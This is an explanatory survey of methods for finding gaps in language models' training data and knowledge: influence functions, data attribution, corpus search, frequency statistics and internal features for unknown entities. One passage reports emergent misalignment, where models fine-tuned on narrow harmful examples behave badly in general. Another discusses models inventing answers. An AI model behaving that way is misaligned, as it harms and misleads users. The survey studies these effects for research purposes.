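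The test of Domino used 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a model that did badly on a known slice of the data. The slice was either rare, affected by a misleading correlation, or full of wrong labels. Domino identified the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. Because it missed nearly two thirds of the slices, an engineer can't take an empty result as a sign that the model has no weak spots. Finding a slice also doesn't show why the model does badly on it. Only the rare slices were short of examples, so someone would still have to count the examples in the training data to tell whether a slice was one of those.

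Domino needs labelled examples from the slice because it can't detect an error without the right answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues also assume that the labelled data come from the same distribution as the training data, so a group missing from one is probably missing from the other. If one person in 100,000 belongs to a group, a labelled set of 50,000 people contains 0.5 members on average. Even the rare slices in the test made up 1% to 10% of their class. Domino can thus find groups with few labelled examples, but not groups with none. To learn how accurate its model is for people with large app debts, the bank would have to lend to some of them and wait to see who repaid, and it would do that only if it already suspected a gap.

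## Which training examples is an answer due to, and can tracing them reveal a gap?

One could also use training data attribution to look for a gap, by tracing a wrong answer back to the examples behind it. If a chatbot gave the wrong birthplace for a scientist, for example, one could rank passages of its training text by how much each contributed to the answer. If none of the top passages mentioned the scientist, one might suspect a coverage gap.

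The usual definition of an example's contribution, called leave-one-out, is the change in the answer after removing that example and retraining the model. Measuring this for each of a million examples takes a million extra training runs, which influence functions are meant to avoid.

### Deriving the formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a classic technique from statistics. Training on $n$ examples picks the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes

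$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the weights should move by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.

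If a model with a single weight $\theta$ is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 9 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$, the best weight is their mean, 4. The gradient for the 9 is $4 - 9 = -5$ and the Hessian is 1, so by the formula, removing the 9 changes the weight by $-5/3$, to 2.33. The correct new weight is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of all three examples, although removing the 9 also removes its curvature. For a mean, the formula always gives $(n-1)/n$ of the true change. That is two thirds here, but with 55,000 examples the error would be negligible.

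To get from weights to answers, one multiplies by the gradient of the loss on the case of interest, $z'$. Removing $z$ changes that loss by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

If the result is positive, the model would do worse on $z'$ without $z$, so $z$ supports the answer.

An example's influence depends on more than its similarity to the case being explained. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. All else equal, a borrower who defaulted has nine times as much influence if the model gave him a 90% chance of repaying as he would if it gave him 10%. An example also has more influence if few other examples push the model against the change it favors, which the Hessian accounts for. Koh and Liang show a handwritten 7 that made their model *less* likely to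 recognize another 7, because the model treated the two as very different.

They checked the formula by removing digits one at a time from a logistic regression's training set and retraining the model each time. For the 500 digits with the largest predicted effects on one test image, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. They made a similar comparison for a small convolutional network but continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again.

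### Why it fails in neural networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum and that the loss has a single lowest point. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. The second also fails in the earlier example where the two features were always equal, with training inputs (0,0) and (1,1) and labels 0 and 1. A model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ fits this data perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so the loss is lowest along a whole line. Its Hessian therefore has no inverse, and the formula is undefined.

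The usual repair adds a small positive number $\lambda$, called damping, to the diagonal of the Hessian. Researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights and so never has negative curvature for common losses. The repaired formula gives a number, but often a poor estimate of what retraining would do. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the discrepancy into five parts:

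- The formula describes small movements from the trained weights, while retraining starts from random ones and may end elsewhere in the trough.
- Damping acts like a spring that holds the weights near their old values.
- Developers often stop training before the minimum. Further training without the example then changes the weights partly because it is further training.
- The formula draws a straight line where the true response curves.
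- In a large network, one can only approximate the inverse.

The team measured these parts on image, text and other tasks. The last two, which are errors in the ordinary sense, were at least ten times smaller than the rest for most networks. The others arise because the repaired formula answers a different question. It closely approximates the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2,$$

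where $\theta^s$ are the trained weights and $D_i$ measures how far the output on example $i$ has moved from the trained model's output. (For squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared difference.) In words, how would this model change if one pushed it to do worse on $z$ while keeping its other outputs and its weights near where they are? Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function.

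They argue that this is often good enough, for instance for finding mislabelled examples. It also removes the effect of extra training from the comparison. But finding out whether a gap in the data would have left a gap in the model requires knowing what training *without* those data would have produced. The repaired formula describes changes to a model that has already learned from the data, so it doesn't estimate this.

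### Making it affordable

A language model with 100 million weights has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, far too many to store. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that avoid storing the full matrix. All three use random projection to compress each example's gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The methods also scale each gradient to the same length, so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate every ranking of influential examples.

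Gradient similarity ignores the curvature and measures only whether training on $z$ would push the weights in the direction that helps with $z'$. TrackStar uses the compressed gradients to estimate which directions are common to many examples, and downweights them. K-FAC approximates the curvature itself. It treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this replaces a matrix of about 350 billion entries with two of about 590,000 each.

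Software is no longer the main obstacle to tracing answers back to training examples. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four graphics processors. But each of their speed tests covered only 512 short training sequences, far less text than a model that size learns from.

### Retraining and unrolling

Some methods keep closer to the leave-one-out definition. One can train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a simple function that predicts the answer from the subset, which is accurate but expensive. Unrolling methods, such as MAGIC and SOURCE, follow the training run that actually took place. Suppose example $z$ was in the batch at step $s$. Without it, the weights after that step would have differed by an amount proportional to its gradient, and later steps would have shrunk or stretched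 the difference. The effect on the final loss for $z'$ is about

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(z',\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $H_t$ the curvature at step $t$. If there is one weight and $\eta_t H_t$ is 0.1, each later step keeps 90% of the difference, and after 20 steps 12% is left.

Unrolling requires the details of the training run, but not a bowl-shaped loss or a finished run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing versions assumed plain gradient descent, while most developers use an optimizer called AdamW. They compared estimates with the real effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For a GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried.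 For a small image network with a high learning rate, the corrected version still reached only 0.09. Errors accumulate with every step, so a long run with large steps is the hardest case. Sindlinger and colleagues left unrolling out of their comparison because it scales poorly with the number of answers to explain.

### Influence against text search

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse, Bae and colleagues, was the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using a refined K-FAC and the reinterpretation of influence functions by Bae's team. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, reading the highest-scoring passages suggested that surface features affected the scores more than meaning did, though later work suggests more abstract matches in larger models.

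Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked whether models use the same kind of document for reasoning as for facts. They argue that reasoning draws on procedural knowledge, meaning text that shows how to solve a kind of problem rather than giving the particular answer. If so, it is weak evidence of a knowledge gap when the training data lacks a worked answer. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for facts, documents supporting the answer were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases, in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

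Traditional text search is often better at finding such documents. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight, and doesn't use the model. Chang and colleagues (2025), who developed TrackStar, found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving text that states a fact.

That comparison could be unfair to influence functions, since a model may not have learned a fact from the sentence that states it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) used a measure closer to influence. The team took one extra training step on the top-ranked passages and recorded how much the probability of the model's sentence changed, up or down. With a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the top BM25 passage changed the probability by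 159% on average, TrackStar's top passage by 4% and a random passage by 2%. With ten passages, TrackStar did no better than random choice. An extra training step is not the same as removing passages from the training data, which the team tested for only four sentences from a model trained on literary texts. In that test, removing the passages chosen by their own method raised the loss most.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why gradient methods lose. The researchers fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, such as an invented function that always returns the same value, so they knew every document that could have taught the model each fact. When a fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When a fact appeared in 50 documents, TRAK recovered fewer than 10% of them. The refined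 K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 still did well, partly because the invented functions had unusual names.

Part of the explanation is the weighting that makes outliers influential in logistic regression. A word's gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the crucial word with 99% confidence, that word gets a hundredth of its full weight, and the other words outweigh it when gradients are averaged over the whole document. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor $1-p$ and averaged only the ten highest-scoring words. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the share that plain gradient similarity recovered from 1% to 100%. Dropping the factor also improved results on another benchmark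 that tests rankings by retraining.

If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one leaves 49, and the model will probably still know the fact. By the leave-one-out definition, the answer is then due to none of the documents, even though together they produced it. Better estimates can't solve this problem because it comes from the definition.

Which training examples an answer is traced to also depends heavily on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that use the same source of information, such as gradients or shared words, but little between methods that use different sources.

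### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential training examples have anything to do with a model's answer. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained that property. They took the test questions that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

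The models had the GPT-2 design and learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. Common Corpus contained little about many of the facts the team wanted to test, so they trained another model on Wikipedia. For each question, they ranked a sample of five million sentences. If the question tested a fact, they also included the sentences removed for that fact. They ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the right answer and their influence on a wrong one. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that were relevant, using whichever of the three approximations had the highest share. All rows except the last use the largest Common Corpus model.

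| Property | Right and wrong version | Relevant sentences in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
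| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | 26% |

Even 26% is far better than chance, since only a tiny fraction of five million sentences mention any one fact. Many of the other grammatical examples were also relevant in a looser sense. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model match "himself" with "boy". K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was weakest on both.

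The team found that only 19% of the Wikipedia model's top ten sentences for each fact under K-FAC named both entities, such as Paris and France. Another 66% named just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling every gradient to the same length makes a single name count for more in a short text. Others shared only the relation, such as "capital of". A sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France could still help by making Paris a more likely answer in general. But someone who saw only the top ten could easily conclude that Wikipedia has no information about where Paris is.

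Text search with BM25 did unusually badly on facts here because the ranking used the difference between the scores for the right and wrong answers. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the shared words cancelled out and BM25 searched for "France" alone. Ranking by the right answer alone improved its results substantially, so the poor result doesn't contradict Chang's. The same cancellation helped BM25 with reflexive pronouns, where it was right every time.

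### What the models lost

Removing sentences with a grammatical pattern from the training data usually removed the models' ability to handle that pattern. For words that need a negative, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The exception was "there" with a quantity, which larger models mostly learned anyway, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences.

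By contrast, accuracy on supported facts fell after removal by only 3.7 percentage points for Common Corpus (from 18.8% to 15.1%) and 3.2 points for Wikipedia (from 20.5% to 17.3%). The team called a fact supported if at least ten sentences named both of its entities.

These averages make the effect look smaller than it was. The team removed sentences only for facts that the full model had learned, and those were a minority. On Common Corpus, the full model had learned about 113 of the 601 supported facts (18.8%), and the filtered model failed on 52 of them. The filtered model also got about 30 facts right that the full model had got wrong, which offsets much of the loss in the average. For example, removing the sentences linking Warsaw and Poland could make a model less likely to name Warsaw instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261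 of about 660 learned facts. If the study counted learned facts the same way throughout, the models lost 40% to 46% of the facts whose sentences were removed.

So a coverage gap often becomes a knowledge gap, but not always. The reason the models kept so many facts is less clear. The filter may have missed some names. It also left in sentences that mention only a very common entity such as France, and a model can sometimes guess an answer from such mentions or from related facts. The removal may not explain every lost fact either, because the team trained each model only once and shuffled the data differently for the two versions. Some facts might have been gained or lost between any two runs. The models were also far smaller than today's chatbots, so the proportions may be different for those.

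### Tracing a concept

A single sentence is a narrow way to specify a behaviour such as flattery or harmful advice, and the ranking may latch onto its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. The concept is a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the activations, found with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and the score for a training example is

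$$\nabla_\theta\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot a(x')\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $a(x')$ are the activations on a test input. The formula estimates how much the example strengthens the concept, whatever words the model then produces.

Concept Influence was tested on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. A 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on four datasets that were half harmful and half benign. The training was then repeated without the top-ranked examples, and another model rated how "evil" the answers were. Removing those examples lowered the rating every time, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions.

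It was no faster, taking 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples against 1,161. A cruder version took 57 seconds and performed about as well in many settings. It ignores the gradients and measures only how strongly $\mathbf{v}$ is present in each example's activations. It therefore searches for examples *about* the concept, which can work when those examples also teach the model the concept, but it doesn't estimate the effect of training on them. Both versions need someone to name the concept first, as TCAV does with a planted hospital tag.

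### Changing the influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with ordinary influence functions. They looked for the fine-tuning examples that teach a model to decline unanswerable questions, such as when AI will take over the world. For four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the examples by influence, either deleted a highly influential 2.5% or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order.

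Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and was not reliably better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the responses worked much better. With the questions unchanged, the models declined more often when the team replaced the responses with refusals and less often when it replaced them with attempts at an answer. Both effects were larger than with randomly chosen examples.

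This makes the ranking useful for deciding which examples to edit. But it doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour, because rewriting them gives the model new things to learn. Deleting the examples tests whether they caused the behaviour, and the ranking failed that test.

The two studies' results may differ because of their data. In Kowal's datasets, half of the examples were harmful and probably taught the bad behaviour almost on their own. In ordinary fine-tuning data, many examples may teach a model when to decline, and the remaining ones can make up for those removed. The model also learned from a huge amount of text before fine-tuning, which these rankings didn't cover.

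### A ranking always has a top

Suppose a chatbot's training text doesn't contain a village mayor's birthday, and the chatbot makes up a date when asked for it. An attribution method will still rank every training example, perhaps with other mayors' birthdays or other news from the village at the top. The invented date may well have come from these. But the list looks much like the list for a fact that the text does contain. For such facts, an average of only 19% of the Wikipedia model's top sentences contained both names. A top ten with no such sentences would therefore not be unusual, so it can't establish that the fact is missing.

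A minimum score doesn't easily solve this, because scores depend on the question's wording, the passages' length and the model's confidence. A sentence about another mayor's birthday shares most of the question's words and could score higher than a long article that gives the right date in passing. One could calibrate a threshold on a model whose training text is known to lack certain facts, such as Sindlinger's filtered one, by checking whether the top scores for those facts are lower. The ranking would still have to cover the whole corpus, not just a sample.

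### Searching the corpus itself

Showing that something is absent requires searching the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, which the institute publishes along with its models. The search is fast because it uses an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Each comparison halves the part of the index left to search, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons.

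If a search for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" returns nothing, the corpus doesn't contain that exact wording, but it may still contain the fact. A passage might call her "Warsaw-born physicist Marie Curie", use her Polish name, give her birthplace in French, or refer to her as "she" in an article whose title gives her name. A table might list her birthplace, or two passages might together imply it, one giving the street where she was born and the other giving the city that street is in. Exact matching misses all of these, and it can't find the procedural knowledge that Ruis's team describes, because that has no fixed wording.

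A match can also wrongly suggest that the model knows a fact. The matching words could come from a novel or a list of common mistakes. Even when the passage is reliable, a match doesn't show that the model learned the fact from it, or learned the fact at all.

Searching for names instead of phrases finds more matches. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for sentences that mention both entities of a fact under any of their known names. Of the 7,731 facts in their benchmark, only 601 had at least ten such sentences in Common Corpus, against 3,221 in Wikipedia. The team found this large coverage gap by counting sentences, before computing any influence scores. The model trained on Common Corpus got 18.8% of the supported facts right, but only 3.6% of the whole list. But the count misses facts stated with pronouns or spread over several sentences, and it includes sentences that mention Paris and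 France without stating how they are related.

Another option is to convert passages to lists of numbers and look for the ones closest in meaning to the fact. This can find paraphrases and translations, but it always returns a closest passage, even if none states the fact, so someone has to read the results. A sensible procedure would collect candidates by searching for both names and meaning, and call the fact absent only if neither search finds a passage that supports it.

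All of these searches need a fact to look for and access to the training data, which many companies don't release. A benchmark can supply thousands of facts, but the searches then check only those.

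## Does a language model hold an internal signal of what it does not know?

Even when outsiders can't search a company's training data, the model itself may contain evidence of what the data lacks. If its activations differ between questions it can and can't answer, anyone with the model's weights could look for that difference. How much the difference would reveal about the training data depends on how closely the model's knowledge matches the facts repeated in that data.

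### Counting mentions

Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how common a fact is by counting relevant documents, and found that models struggle with facts that few documents support. Such counts are rough because a text search misses mentions that use pronouns and confuses things that share a name.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) produced better counts by labelling every person, place or thing mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's own links, a program that identifies names, and another that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. In an article about a quarterback, "Buffalo" can then count as his football team in one sentence and as the city in another. At least 97% of the passages retrieved this way mentioned the right thing, compared with as low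 as 27% for a search that used every known alias.

The team trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on this text and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about things with Wikipedia pages. The best predictor of a right answer was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer. It worked better than counting passages that mention either one alone, or counting views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which researchers often use instead. The models answered about 7% of questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 passages but hardly any better on rarer ones, though even the largest models tested were small by current standards.

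How often a fact appears in the training data doesn't determine whether a model knows it. Gottesman and colleagues checked one model every 20,000 training steps and found that it both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of the facts with over 1,000 mentions and learned 8% of those with ten or fewer. Among frequent facts, the ones it got right came slightly more often from passages that name both the subject and the answer. The team suggests testing whether this correlation is causal by replacing pronouns with names.

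### The more familiar country

Frequency also influences which wrong answer a model gives. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but the training text they used mentions France about three times as often.

At many points during training, researchers fitted a regression to predict which of two countries a model would choose as larger. The regression used three predictors: which name had occurred more often so far, which name came first in the question, and which country was really larger. The researchers then left out one predictor at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. In small models trained from scratch, the choices first followed frequency, then position in the question, and finally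 true size. The last stage appeared only if worked comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the training text. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so picking the more frequent name often gives the right answer.

To test whether the data caused this, Chan and colleagues chose training passages so that every country was mentioned roughly equally often. The frequency stage became much weaker, and the models learned the real comparison sooner. Choosing passages this way also changes what the text is about, and the team couldn't rule out that this contributed to the result.

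OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data, showed the same order without any added comparisons. At the earliest available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, name frequency best predicted its choices in 15 of 18 kinds of question, including eight of the nine where the correct answer is the smaller or lower item and the more frequent name is usually wrong. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare countries by area. In the small models trained from scratch, the bias toward frequent names weakened but never disappeared, and accuracy stayed higher when the right answer was also the more frequent name.

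### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, one can estimate how many errors to expect without testing the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as their example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's, so a model must either have read it or guess. How often it has to guess depends on how often it is asked about people whose birthdays were not in its training text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the training text alone. If one birthday statement is removed at random, the remaining text lacks that person's birthday only if it was stated once. The share of birthday statements that occur once is therefore the chance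 that a random statement gives a birthday found nowhere else in the text. This is roughly the chance that the next statement from the same source would give a new birthday.

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, about a fifth of further birthday statements would concern people the text hasn't covered. A base model, trained only to imitate text, gives specific dates about as often as its training text does. It will therefore guess dates for these people too, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. As a rule of thumb, the model will then get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

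The theorem behind the rule subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$e \;\ge\; q - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $e$ is the error rate, $q$ is the share of the $N$ training statements that are the only one on their question, and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, here 364. With a billion statements and a share of 20%, the second and third terms take off about half a percentage point each, which leaves 19%. With a million statements, the third term alone takes off 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum is below 8%.

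The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration. For the set of all answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364, $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model produces an answer from that set and how often one occurs in the training text. Ordinary training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if the two frequencies differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

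The share is a fraction of statements rather than people. Suppose a text gives two celebrities' birthdays 40 times each and 20 other people's birthdays once each. Although 20 of the 22 people appear only once, the share is 20%, because they account for 20 of the 100 statements. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up.

The proof assumes that the answers are random and unrelated, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the text contains no mistakes, and that questions come up in the same proportions as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. This seems right when the text contains mistakes, but users who asked only about Einstein would presumably see fewer errors.

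The result also doesn't apply to a finished chatbot, because developers can train a base model further to say "I don't know" more often. A model that always gives that answer makes no errors, though it is badly calibrated in the sense of $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that remain in chatbots on benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

The predicted errors concern people who don't appear in the training text at all, so a model could memorize every fact that appears once and still face the same minimum. The share of such facts therefore estimates the size of a coverage gap without anyone having to name a missing fact, which neither tracing nor searching could do. But it gives only the size, and computing it still requires the training text.

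Real models can do much worse than the minimum. The models that Gottesman's team trained often failed on facts that appeared in several passages, even though *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved an earlier version of the bound, found no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. The bound allows for an ideal learner that remembers anything it has read once, and small models aren't close to that.

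### Estimating frequency from the inside

If frequency affects how a model stores a fact, one might be able to work backwards from the activations to the data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tried this with relations such as "capital of". A language model passes the activations for "France" through many nonlinear steps before it produces "Paris". For some relations, a single linear formula does nearly the same job for every subject:

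$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the activation vector at the subject's name in a middle layer and $\mathbf{o}$ is the vector from which the model produces its answer. The researchers computed $W$ by averaging the model's gradients over eight examples of the relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the vector for one subject, say Miles Davis, so that the model would name another musician's instrument. They call the share of successful edits causality.

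Across 24 relations, causality rose with the average number of times the subject and object occurred together in the training text (correlation 0.82). The frequency of the subject or object alone predicted causality less well. Causality was reliably above 0.9 once the average reached one to two thousand joint occurrences in the two larger models, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, and about four thousand in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which the team had checkpoints, this held regardless of how early in training the average reached that level.

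A model can know a relation even when there is no good linear formula for it. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, although stars and their constellations occurred together only 21 times on average in its training data and the linear formula's causality score was 44%.

Merullo and colleagues then trained a regression on one model to predict word counts in its training text from causality and related measures, and applied it to another model as if that model's training text were secret. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten. When the regression was trained on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates for the object alone, such as "Paris", were correct. Using only the model's output probabilities and accuracy gave 42%, and always guessing the average gave 31%. When the regression was trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, 49%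 of its estimates were correct, compared with 41% for guessing the average.

Individual estimates could be far off. The regression estimated that "Portuguese" occurred 845,000 times in GPT-J's training text, when the true count was 561,000, and that the constellation Boötes occurred 975,000 times, when the true count was 2,817. Princess Diana's true count was 27,094, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the question of who Prince William's mother is and 131 from the same question about Prince Harry.

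The count that matters for finding coverage gaps is how often a subject and object occur together, and the regression's reported estimates of it were barely better than guessing the average. The researchers also used only words and pairs that occurred more than once, so the regression's data included none with a count of zero. The regression can roughly indicate which words are common in a closed corpus, but it can't establish that a fact is missing.

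### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a more direct signal. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They then searched the concepts learned by sparse autoencoders, usually called features, for ones that respond only to known names or only to unknown ones.

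For each feature, the researchers computed the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do. To find features that work for every type of name, they ranked them by their worst difference among the four types. The best ones were in the middle layers. One responded to known names such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and an invented Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features were also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. This is the study's closest test of the features against a gap in the data, since the labels otherwise come from the models' own answers.

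Like information detected by a probe, a feature can be present without affecting the output, so the team tested whether these features affected it. They asked Google's chat version of the smaller Gemma model, which sometimes declines questions about unfamiliar names, 100 questions about such names. While the model processed the end of each question, they added a large multiple of a feature's direction to its activations.

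Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, though, it made the model stop declining and make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

These additions were about twice the size of the activations themselves, and changes that large could have effects that never occur in normal use. As controls, the team added random features at the same strength. They got better evidence from the opposite edit, changing the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, which shows that the model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer. This result is also stronger evidence about invention than the Wilson Brown example, because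 a model that stops declining questions about names it knows nothing about can do little except invent answers. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

The team also found a likely mechanism for the effect. Attention heads copy information from one word's position to another's, and some heads later in the network copy facts from the name to the end of the question. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too, so the model retrieved less information about a player it could have described.

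### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced a related circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default. According to Brzezinka's summary of their work in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the circuit includes "known answer" features, which normally switch the refusal off, and the model gives false answers when these features misfire.

Suppose a model's training data includes many texts about a novelist but not her birthday. Her name could still activate the known-answer features, which would switch off the refusal, and the model would then produce a plausible date. The model could give this kind of false answer even if it correctly detected that the name was familiar, because that familiarity would switch off the refusal whether or not the model knew the answer.

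The Gemma results only partly fit this account. If Gemma also declined by default, adding the known-name feature should have cut refusals sharply, but it barely reduced them. The team may have picked the wrong feature or strength, or models trained by different companies may decline in different ways.

### Errors about familiar subjects

If familiarity can prevent a refusal even when the model lacks the fact, an internal signal should fail on exactly those errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 12,293 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The paper contrasts completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", where the model probably has no relevant information, with saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where the model uses an association it learned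 because the two names often occur together.

To sort the errors, they blocked the model's attention from the end of the question to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, since it depended on the subject. They called the rest unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

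They then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUC for LLaMA, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on activations at the end of the question | 0.69 | 0.93 |
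| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Views of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal did well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. The number of page views, which doesn't depend on the model's internals, did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated errors. This suggests that much of what the probes detect there is how well known the subject is.

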